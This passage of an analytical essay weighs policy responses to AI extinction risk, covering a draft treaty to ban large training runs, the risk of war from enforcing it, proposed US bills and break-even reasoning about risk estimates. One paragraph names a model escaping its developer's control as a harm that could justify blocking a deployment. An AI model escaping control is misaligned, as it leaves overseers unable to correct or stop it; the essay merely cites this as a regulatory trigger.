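| Sanctions | 5 million | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| Military action | 20 million | 0.24 | 3.7% |

The last column also depends on how well the milder measures work. If licences and fines alone removed 90% of the risk, military action would break even only at a starting risk of about 33%.

### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has drafted a treaty that would use most of these measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training an AI with more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside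 a monitored facility.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough for long. The team cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and protected whistleblowers.

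Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracing sales and checking for unusual power consumption. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. But these inspections would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would also run their own checks on each other.

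Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, and there is credible evidence that a country is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, any member may sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. This also applies to countries that never signed. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and can still become a target.

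The team would apply the ban to non-signatories because a narrower agreement wouldn't gain much time. If the United States paused alone, the team expects the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped but let everyone else continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The team says that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate these measures. In the table, 10% is more than enough for military action, but the table leaves out the benefits of AI that a ban would delay, so it doesn't address whether a halt is the best option.

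### How much policing a ban needs

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some technologies might require far more intrusive policing. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, so no city would be safe if even one person in a million wanted to use one.

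Bostrom thinks a world like that could survive only with extremely effective policing, strong global governance or both. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software and human officers watch for forbidden activity. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't recommend building the system now, and he accepts that it could make a permanent tyranny more likely. He claims that if a civilization-destroying technology can be discovered, a world without these powers will probably be devastated when somebody discovers it.

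An obvious objection is that enforcing a ban could lead to something as bad as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. His guess was 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if only one country was left. If these guesses are right and such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, a world state would have to reduce AI risk by about 20 percentage points to be worthwhile, while enforcement by separate countries would have to reduce it by far less.

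Enforcing a ban on AI may not yet require Bostrom's cameras. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a bomb in a kitchen. Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, though Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a dictatorship could stop every country from getting them. But if algorithms keep improving, building superintelligence will take fewer chips and become harder to detect, and a ban that began with data centres would need more and more surveillance to keep working.

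The governance team concedes that governments could abuse its system for tracking chips and researchers, but replies that without a ban, one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence to be controllable, though anyone who also expects it to be widely shared would have less reason to accept the surveillance.

### Accepting some risk of war

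In a 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not agreed to the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to uphold the ban.

He would risk retaliation to enforce the ban, but he didn't propose using nuclear weapons to do so. Speaking off the cuff in an earlier interview, he had imagined a treaty with nuclear enforcement, but a commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quotes him retracting this and apologising. If North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret data centre from stolen chips and refused to shut it down, he would have the great powers destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond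 with a nuclear attack, but he would go ahead even if it might.

If enforcing a ban added two percentage points to the probability of a war that kills a billion people, it would add 20 million expected deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the ban would offset the added war deaths if it cut extinction risk by about a quarter of a point. If it halved extinction risk, it would break even at a starting risk of about 0.5%.

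This sum leaves out a lot, so enforcement may be harder to justify than it appears. A ban, like a pause, delays the benefits of AI. If AI would have prevented a tenth of ordinary deaths over ten years, the delay results in 62 million deaths, three times the number expected from the added risk of war.

The ban might also fail. If it has only a 30% chance of holding, it has to cut extinction risk by 0.8 percentage points when it does hold to offset the danger of war, which exists whether or not the ban holds. If a failed ban also drives development into secret military projects and so adds one point of extinction risk, a successful ban has to cut the risk by more than three points.

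People could also misjudge how much risk the ban removes. A government that expected the ban to cut the risk by one percentage point would think it was saving four times as many lives as it was risking. If the real cut was a tenth of a point, it would be risking more than twice as many lives as it saved.

Most worryingly, this calculation can justify violence to avert a very small risk. A strike certain to kill 1,000 people would count as justified if it removed a one in eight million chance of extinction. Nobody can tell such a small probability from zero, so a government could use this reasoning to excuse almost any attack. On the impersonal view, even less risk would justify violence, because a war matters mainly if it ends humanity. If one in a hundred of these billion-death wars did so, two extra percentage points of war risk would add only 0.02 points of extinction risk.

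Enforcing a ban might not make war more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the danger of war as lowest under a halt. If that is right, the risk of war under an enforced ban should be compared with the risk without one, which is already serious.

#### One data centre

For a single strike, the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone matters more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence reports of a forbidden data centre are right and, if they are, a 10% chance that the project would produce a superintelligence nobody else would have built. Leaving the data centre alone then adds a risk of extinction equal to a twentieth of the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone. If a strike has a 2% chance of starting the billion-death war, it breaks even in expected deaths when superintelligence has about a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the chance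 of war is 8%, the break-even probability rises to about 20%.

One commenter on the *Time* article wrote that Yudkowsky's plan makes sense for someone who thinks doom is more than 99% likely, but is "absolutely insane" below 20%. The commenter was thinking of strikes on China. A 20% cut-off isn't unreasonable for a strike on a major nuclear power, but one so high would be hard to defend on expected deaths alone if the target were a small country that couldn't retaliate.

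In the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter who put the risk at about 1% said most people would agree at that level that the proposals were deranged, while at 50% or more everyone would support them. Another replied that a 1% risk still means 80 million expected deaths, which would justify decades of safety research. That risk wouldn't justify this strike, though, because the strike would remove only a twentieth of the danger, saving about four million lives in expectation while risking 20 million.

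Yudkowsky argues that stating the threat plainly makes war less likely, because the other side knows what to avoid. He suggests that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A commenter corrected this account, saying that Hitler consulted his foreign minister, who had persuaded himself that the British were bluffing. If so, a clear warning isn't enough. A government that thinks AI is safe would also have to believe that the great powers fear AI enough to go to war over it.

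### The ethics of striking first

Most people don't think attacking someone is justified just because the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. They usually also ask whether force is necessary, whether the harm is proportionate to the danger and whether the danger is imminent.

The draft agreement explicitly adopts necessity and proportionality. Force has to be a last resort except in emergencies, and members have to limit harm to civilians where practical, stop once the danger is over and publicly explain what they attacked and why. Even a strike expected to prevent more harm than it causes is unnecessary, and therefore wrong, if cutting off the supply of chips would have worked. The executive council reviews each strike afterwards, but if it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

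Imminence is the hardest condition to meet. International law allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers include one that is about to happen, but a data centre under construction is neither. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had made the right decision, but pointed out that the strike was unlawful and knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that hasn't attacked anyone. Others noted that neither Osirak nor a similar Israeli strike on Syria in 2007 led to war, but in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

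There is a decent argument for relaxing the condition that a threat be imminent before a state may attack. Waiting leaves time for other solutions and better evidence, but with superintelligence the last chance to act may come before the danger is visible, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. However, if a forecast were enough to justify an attack, states could justify attacking almost anyone. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

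How sure a government must be also depends on the claim in question. Satellite photographs and chip records might prove that a data centre exists, but not that the AI inside would kill everyone, and experts' estimates of that probability vary enormously. So a government could show a foreign state evidence that that state had broken the ban, but not evidence that would persuade every reasonable person that the ban was worth a war.

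Unlike foreigners, people at home who object to a law can at least vote against it. The LessWrong commenter who put the risk at 1% wanted either proof that it was closer to 50% or a "bribe" of far more money for research into extending life. This demand seems sensible, because a government that can't show people why they should give up the benefits of AI can try to replace some of what they lose. The governance team similarly suggests offering countries security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses in return for joining.

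### The tests proposed in Congress

American lawmakers are debating much milder powers. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

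Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that to block a model under this draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

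Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department couldn't block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of not issuing one. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. Calvin thinks it would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

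The required harm of fifty deaths is a low threshold, since even a one in 164 million chance of human extinction would cause that many deaths in expectation. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" is harder to meet. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, and another is certain to enable a $1.1 billion cyberattack next month. The first would cause 82 million deaths in expectation, but a court might well find that only the second poses an imminent risk.

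An imminence test makes more sense for an airstrike than for an order delaying a product. If a court wrongly blocks a model for three months, the company loses money and its customers wait. Bombing the wrong building is a much worse mistake, so a government should need less evidence to block a model than to order a strike. Yet Anthropic's draft would require proof of imminent harm before a court could block a model, while the draft treaty would allow military action before a dangerous system exists.

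In June, Anthropic published a framework that would give governments the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). After the company's draft bill leaked, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He added that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see become law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Semafor reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune are working on another bill.

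### Why advocates of state force reject private violence

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* describes two incidents that month as signs that AI may be starting to provoke violence, as some earlier technologies did. Some opponents of AI regulation say that anyone who really expects extinction should approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky and other advocates of a ban firmly reject this.

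His main argument is that attacks can't prevent the catastrophe. If one researcher or executive disappeared, another would take their place, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, not save 5% of humanity. In the earlier formula, the proportional reduction is zero, so the benefit is zero however high the risk is. A worldwide ban is different because it would stop the replacements too.

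Attacks would also make a ban less likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that the news would be about crimes and victims instead of AI risk, and that employees would unite against critics. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cites a 2021 review by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which reading about nonviolent protest increased people's support for a cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent protest had no significant effect. Another commenter suspects that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works, but nobody has offered good evidence that violence would work here.

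Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long on whether violence works, since attempted murder is also wrong for ordinary moral reasons. He does also distinguish lawful force from other violence on principle. Under a good law, people know in advance what will bring force against them and can avoid it by obeying, which is impossible with an attacker who answers to no one. *You can't trust violence* takes the same position, and its author once phoned AI companies to warn their security teams about an activist who had disappeared after hinting at violence.

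## How precise the estimate must be

An estimate of the risk is precise enough for a decision if every credible value is on the same side of the break-even probability. Published estimates of the risk from AI run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Some decisions can be made despite this wide range, because their break-even probabilities or limits are near its ends or outside it.

| Choice | Break-even or limit | Estimates below it | Estimates above it | Do the estimates agree? |
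|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet Kent's limit for colliders | $10^{-15}$ a year | None | Every stated figure | Yes |
| Meet the UK's lower limit for nuclear plants | One in a million a year (0.0075% over 75 years) | Possibly LeCun's "below 0.01%" | All the others | Nearly all |
| Meet the UK's upper limit for nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 a year (0.75% over 75 years) | LeCun, superforecasters (0.38%) | AI specialists (3%), AI researchers (median 5%) | No |
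| Adopt AI for 10% growth, with a risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | Superforecasters, AI specialists | AI researchers (just), Amodei (10–25%) | No |
| Launch now or never, for 20 more years of life | 33% | The medians of all the expert surveys | Gloor (70%), Yampolskiy (99.9%) | Most |
| Launch now or never, for 1,400 years of life | 97% | Nearly all | Yampolskiy | Nearly all |

Disagreement among experts therefore matters most to people whose break-even probability is between about 0.4% and 25%. A regulator who insists on $10^{-15}$ doesn't need a forecast. Someone who accepts the 97% figure doesn't need one to choose between proceeding now and never proceeding, but would still need one to decide how long to wait.

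The break-even is sometimes harder to estimate than the risk. In Jones's one-off model with 10% growth, it is 1.9% at a risk aversion of 3, 4.9% at 2 and about 10% at 1.5. Someone who was certain that the risk was 5% would adopt AI at a risk aversion of 1.5 but refuse it at 2 or 3. This person needs to work out how much people gain from getting richer, and a better forecast of the risk wouldn't help.

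Some of these comparisons also mix definitions, and a little work to match them could change the decision more than much longer work on the forecast. Jones's 4.9% is a probability of extinction if people adopt AI. The researchers' 5% covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, and it isn't conditional on anyone building the AI that would cause it. If there is a 60% chance that people build such an AI, the probability of catastrophe given that they build it is 8.3%. If half of the catastrophes would be extinctions, the figure to compare with 4.9% is 4.2%, and the planner should adopt AI. If nine in ten would be, the figure is 7.5%, and the planner should refuse.

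### Break-even analysis in regulation

US regulators have a similar problem when they cannot quantify some of a rule's benefits. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, recommends working out how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to break even. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version of the circular in November 2023, but an executive order reinstated it in early 2025.

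The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a rule to help drivers see what is behind their cars. The Department of Transportation adopted it partly because of benefits it couldn't quantify. Many of the people hit by reversing cars are very young children, and sometimes the driver is the child's own parent, so the standard \$9 million for a statistical life may be too low. Disabled and old people are also at risk and find it unusually hard to protect themselves. The rule would also make parking easier.

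Suppose such a rule costs \$600 million a year, has measurable benefits of \$400 million and saves 40 lives. For the rule to break even, the other benefits have to be worth \$200 million, or \$5 million per life saved. An official can ask whether a parent's lifelong anguish and everything else on the list could plausibly add up to \$5 million, even though nobody can say exactly what that anguish is worth.

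Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, points out that the final decision belongs to the president and his appointees, and presents break-even analysis as a way for analysts to help them make it. The official guidance likewise treats the method as one aid among several. Sunstein would go further and let it decide nearly every case in which uncertainty prevents a full calculation. That seems too ambitious, because when the plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point, officials still have to judge whether the benefits are large enough to support the rule.

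#### Clancy's study of science and pandemics

Break-even analysis can also settle an argument between forecasters without anyone deciding who is right. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science is a good idea. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it also brings forward the time when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He studies this biological danger and leaves out catastrophes caused by AI itself.

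He starts with a parent who could delay that dangerous time by a year by pausing science for a year. Let $d$ be the extra chance per year of dying once the danger begins, and $U$ the value of a life. The pause spares the parent's child one year of danger. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born either, so the pause is worth $2dU$. But it also costs the grandchild a year of progress, which Clancy estimates would have made their life 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through health. The pause breaks even when

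$$2d = 0.125\% + 0.261\%, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \approx 0.2\% \text{ a year.}$$

His full model covers the whole world and assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person. The break-even is about 0.16% a year, equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years.

Clancy took his forecasts of the danger from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of 0.0021% a year, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385%, about 18 times as much. This is like adding a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 every 48 years by the superforecasters' figure, or every two and a half years by the experts'. Yet the break-even is about 77 times the superforecasters' figure and four times the experts', so both groups' forecasts favour continuing with science. Either using a more realistic model of health or assuming that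 the danger starts next year lowers the break-even to 0.13%, which is still more than three times the experts' figure.

The agreement disappears when Clancy adds the possibility that an engineered virus ends civilisation. The experts' figure for this is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The answer also depends on the value of the long-run future, which he measures in years of the present world's total welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, pausing is better only if the future is worth at least 19,000 to 91,000 such years, depending on the version of the model. On the experts' figures, the threshold is 95 to 472 years. Someone who valued the future at 1,000 years would have to decide which group to believe. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

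### What a better estimate is worth

When the break-even probability is inside the credible range, one can calculate how much a better estimate would help. This is called the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if people learn an uncertain quantity before deciding.

Suppose that building superintelligence successfully is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and not building is worth 0. Building is then worth

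$$(1-p) - 9p = 1 - 10p,$$

so the break-even is 10%. Suppose also that the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The average is 21%, at which building is worth −1.1, so people who can't learn more should not build. If they could learn the true risk first, they would build at 2%, which is worth 0.8, and refuse at 40%. The average result is 0.4 instead of 0, so learning the risk is worth 0.4, or two fifths of the value of success.

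People should refuse whether the risk is 20% or 40%, so learning which it is has no value. This table shows some other pairs.

| Possible risks, equally likely | Best choice without learning more | Value of learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 8% | Build | 0 |
| 9% or 11% | Either | 0.05 |
| 2% or 16% | Build | 0.3 |
| 2% or 40% | Don't build | 0.4 |
| 20% or 40% | Don't build | 0 |

In the second row, the average risk is exactly at the break-even point, but a better estimate is worth little because a mistake would do little harm. Building at a risk of 11% loses only 0.1. Information is worth most when the possible risks are far above and far below the break-even point.

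Real research would give only imperfect evidence about the true risk. Suppose a study can tell the 2% case from the 40% case, but is wrong one time in five. After a reassuring result, the average risk is still 9.6%, and building is worth only 0.04. Since half of the results are reassuring, the study is worth 0.02, a twentieth of the value of perfect knowledge. If the study is wrong one time in four, the average risk after a reassuring result is 11.5%. People should then refuse to build whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing even though the question is important.

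The same method gives some support to Shulman's remark that credible risk estimates would be worth more to him than billions of dollars. Suppose the US government is considering spending 1% of GDP, or \$310 billion, on safety each year for ten years to remove 3% of the risk. At \$10 million per life, that reduction is worth about \$10 billion a year if the risk is 0.1% and about \$1 trillion a year if it is 10%. If the two risk levels are equally likely, the government should spend the money. But if it could learn the true risk first, it would have an even chance of avoiding a net loss of about \$300 billion a year, so the information is worth about \$150 billion a year.

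### Averages and unknown odds

If people make a choice only once and can't learn anything more beforehand, the average probability is all that counts in an expected-value calculation. With a risk of either 2% or 40%, the expected value of building is

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times (-3) = -1.1,$$

exactly what it would be if everyone knew that the risk was 21%. People may feel far less sure of themselves in the first case, but the feeling gives them no extra reason to build or to refuse.

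The average can be very different from the most likely value. Someone who sees a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 95% has an average of 10.4%. With a break-even of 10%, they should refuse to build, even though they think the risk is probably only 1%. With the same break-even, a planner would build if they used the AI researchers' median of 5%, but not if they used the mean of 16.2%.

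Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. They would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, even when they can choose which colour wins. One way to represent this preference is to judge each option by its worst credible probability. If the risk of building is between 2% and 12%, with an average of 7%, building has an expected value of 0.3 at the average but −0.2 at 12%, so someone who follows the worst-case rule would refuse. If research narrowed the range to 6–8%, they would build, so a more precise estimate can be valuable to them even if the average stays at 7%.

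This rule doesn't always favour caution about AI, because the odds of a bad outcome without building are also unknown. A world without superintelligence might suffer an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. If the worst credible result of not building is worth −1 instead of 0, the same person should build, since −0.2 is better than −1. Whoever decides which estimates are credible also has great power over what the rule recommends. Including Yampolskiy's 99.9% would make building look terrible, however many forecasters disagreed.

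Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) says that cost-benefit analysis works well only when analysts can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. Regulators have no agreed alternative for catastrophes whose probability they can't quantify, such as those that might follow a climate tipping point, although decision science has made progress since the 2003 guidance.

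### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments shouldn't use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

Forecasters can count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like superintelligence has happened before. They can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers use the frequency of small impacts to estimate that of large ones, and physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government policy. That leaves personal judgements, which vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts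 gave 12% or more for extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Those estimates were at least a hundredfold apart, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster's extinction estimates are accurate, because someone who predicts elections very well may still predict extinction very badly. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. Under the usual scoring rules, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, to show that the first is better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

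That conclusion is too strong. The overall scores would hardly differ, but one could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If those forecasts are right, about 20 out of 2,000 such events should happen. In the thought experiment only about ten would, a noticeable shortfall. Still, this would test forecasts of ordinary rare events and wouldn't show who is right about AI, so the objection about elections and extinction remains.

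Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards.

A survey by Kestin and Soares at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how easily people's estimates change. A short talk by Soares, a moderated conversation and a question session, about an hour in all, raised the self-selected audience's median estimate from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

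The width of the bands makes the change look larger than it was. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even so, an estimate that an hour's discussion can move by 20 points is weakly supported, and anyone who relies on it should allow for a wide range. But the move from 50% to 70% wouldn't change any of the choices in the first table.

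#### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reply is that people have to choose even without a precise estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when "doing nothing" is one of the options.

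A commenter on the essay argued that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they also can't justify Narayanan and Kapoor's confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The commenter agreed with their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

They answer such criticism by arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, who must justify their numbers because a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom over a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument against a ban based on one forecaster's estimate of 20%. But a company that builds superintelligence also exposes people to a danger that they might reasonably reject, and many of them would want the company to justify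 its low estimate.

The advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible is a break-even analysis with the threshold set at about zero, which is stricter than necessary. A policy that breaks even at a risk of 0.1% would fail this test but would be worthwhile at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor say the superforecasters' estimates are the ones to prefer if one uses any forecasts, though they add that even these may be far too high. Still, a government that required every policy to be worthwhile at zero risk would never buy insurance.

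*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* also sets a low threshold for action, arguing that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. This is convincing for cheap measures, but the 1% is only the chance that the technology is developed. If it then had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 0.1%, which would hardly justify spending 1% of GDP on safety.

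So the criticism is strongest for choices that require giving up a lot and whose break-even probability is in the middle of the range, such as whether to build superintelligence at all. Present forecasts can't settle those choices. Koessler and colleagues also don't want risk estimates to decide anything by themselves, but would give them more weight if they became more reliable.

Another commenter raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but we can't make an equivalent assumption for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a working product. The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here, but stating which policies each estimate assumes would be enough to solve the problem.

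### Estimates close to zero or one

The chance that the forecaster has made a mistake matters most for extreme estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let $a$ be the report's figure, $f$ the chance that its argument is flawed, and $b$ the probability of the catastrophe if it is. The probability one should actually use is

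$$(1-f)\,a + f\,b.$$

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals, and many flawed papers would still not be retracted. The flaw could be in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case or in the arithmetic. Hospitals try hard to get drug doses right, yet about 1–2% of doses are wrong. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because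 one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

This limits how low a probability can go when it rests on a single argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. With the one in a thousand figures, the probability would still be one in a million, the same as for the report that said one in a billion. Kent made a similar complaint about the Brookhaven calculations, because neither group said how confident it was in the assumptions behind its bound.

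More arguments can lower the floor if they are independent. With the same figures, bringing the probability down to $10^{-15}$ would take four independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Four arguments about the same collider would probably rely on some of the same physics, so the true floor would be higher.

A rough guess at the chance that a model is wrong is often good enough, though Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model can't be used to estimate this chance, so the correction is also a guess. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk of AI catastrophe this century is 0.01%, but admits a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would accept the researchers' median of 5%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.26%. Averaged over 75 years, the yearly risk rises from just above the UK's one-in-a-million limit to about 35 times that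 limit.

The correction hardly changes estimates in the middle of the range. If someone has an argument that the risk is 10%, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really 5%, their estimate falls only to 9.5%.

The chance that an argument is flawed also matters when the estimate is near certainty, because allowing for it lowers the estimate. If someone has an argument that the risk is 99.9%, but there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 5%, they should put the overall risk at about 90%. That is below the 97% break-even in Bostrom's simplest model, so their choice would change from never launching to launching now. To keep their estimate above the break-even, they would have to be about 97% sure that their argument was sound.
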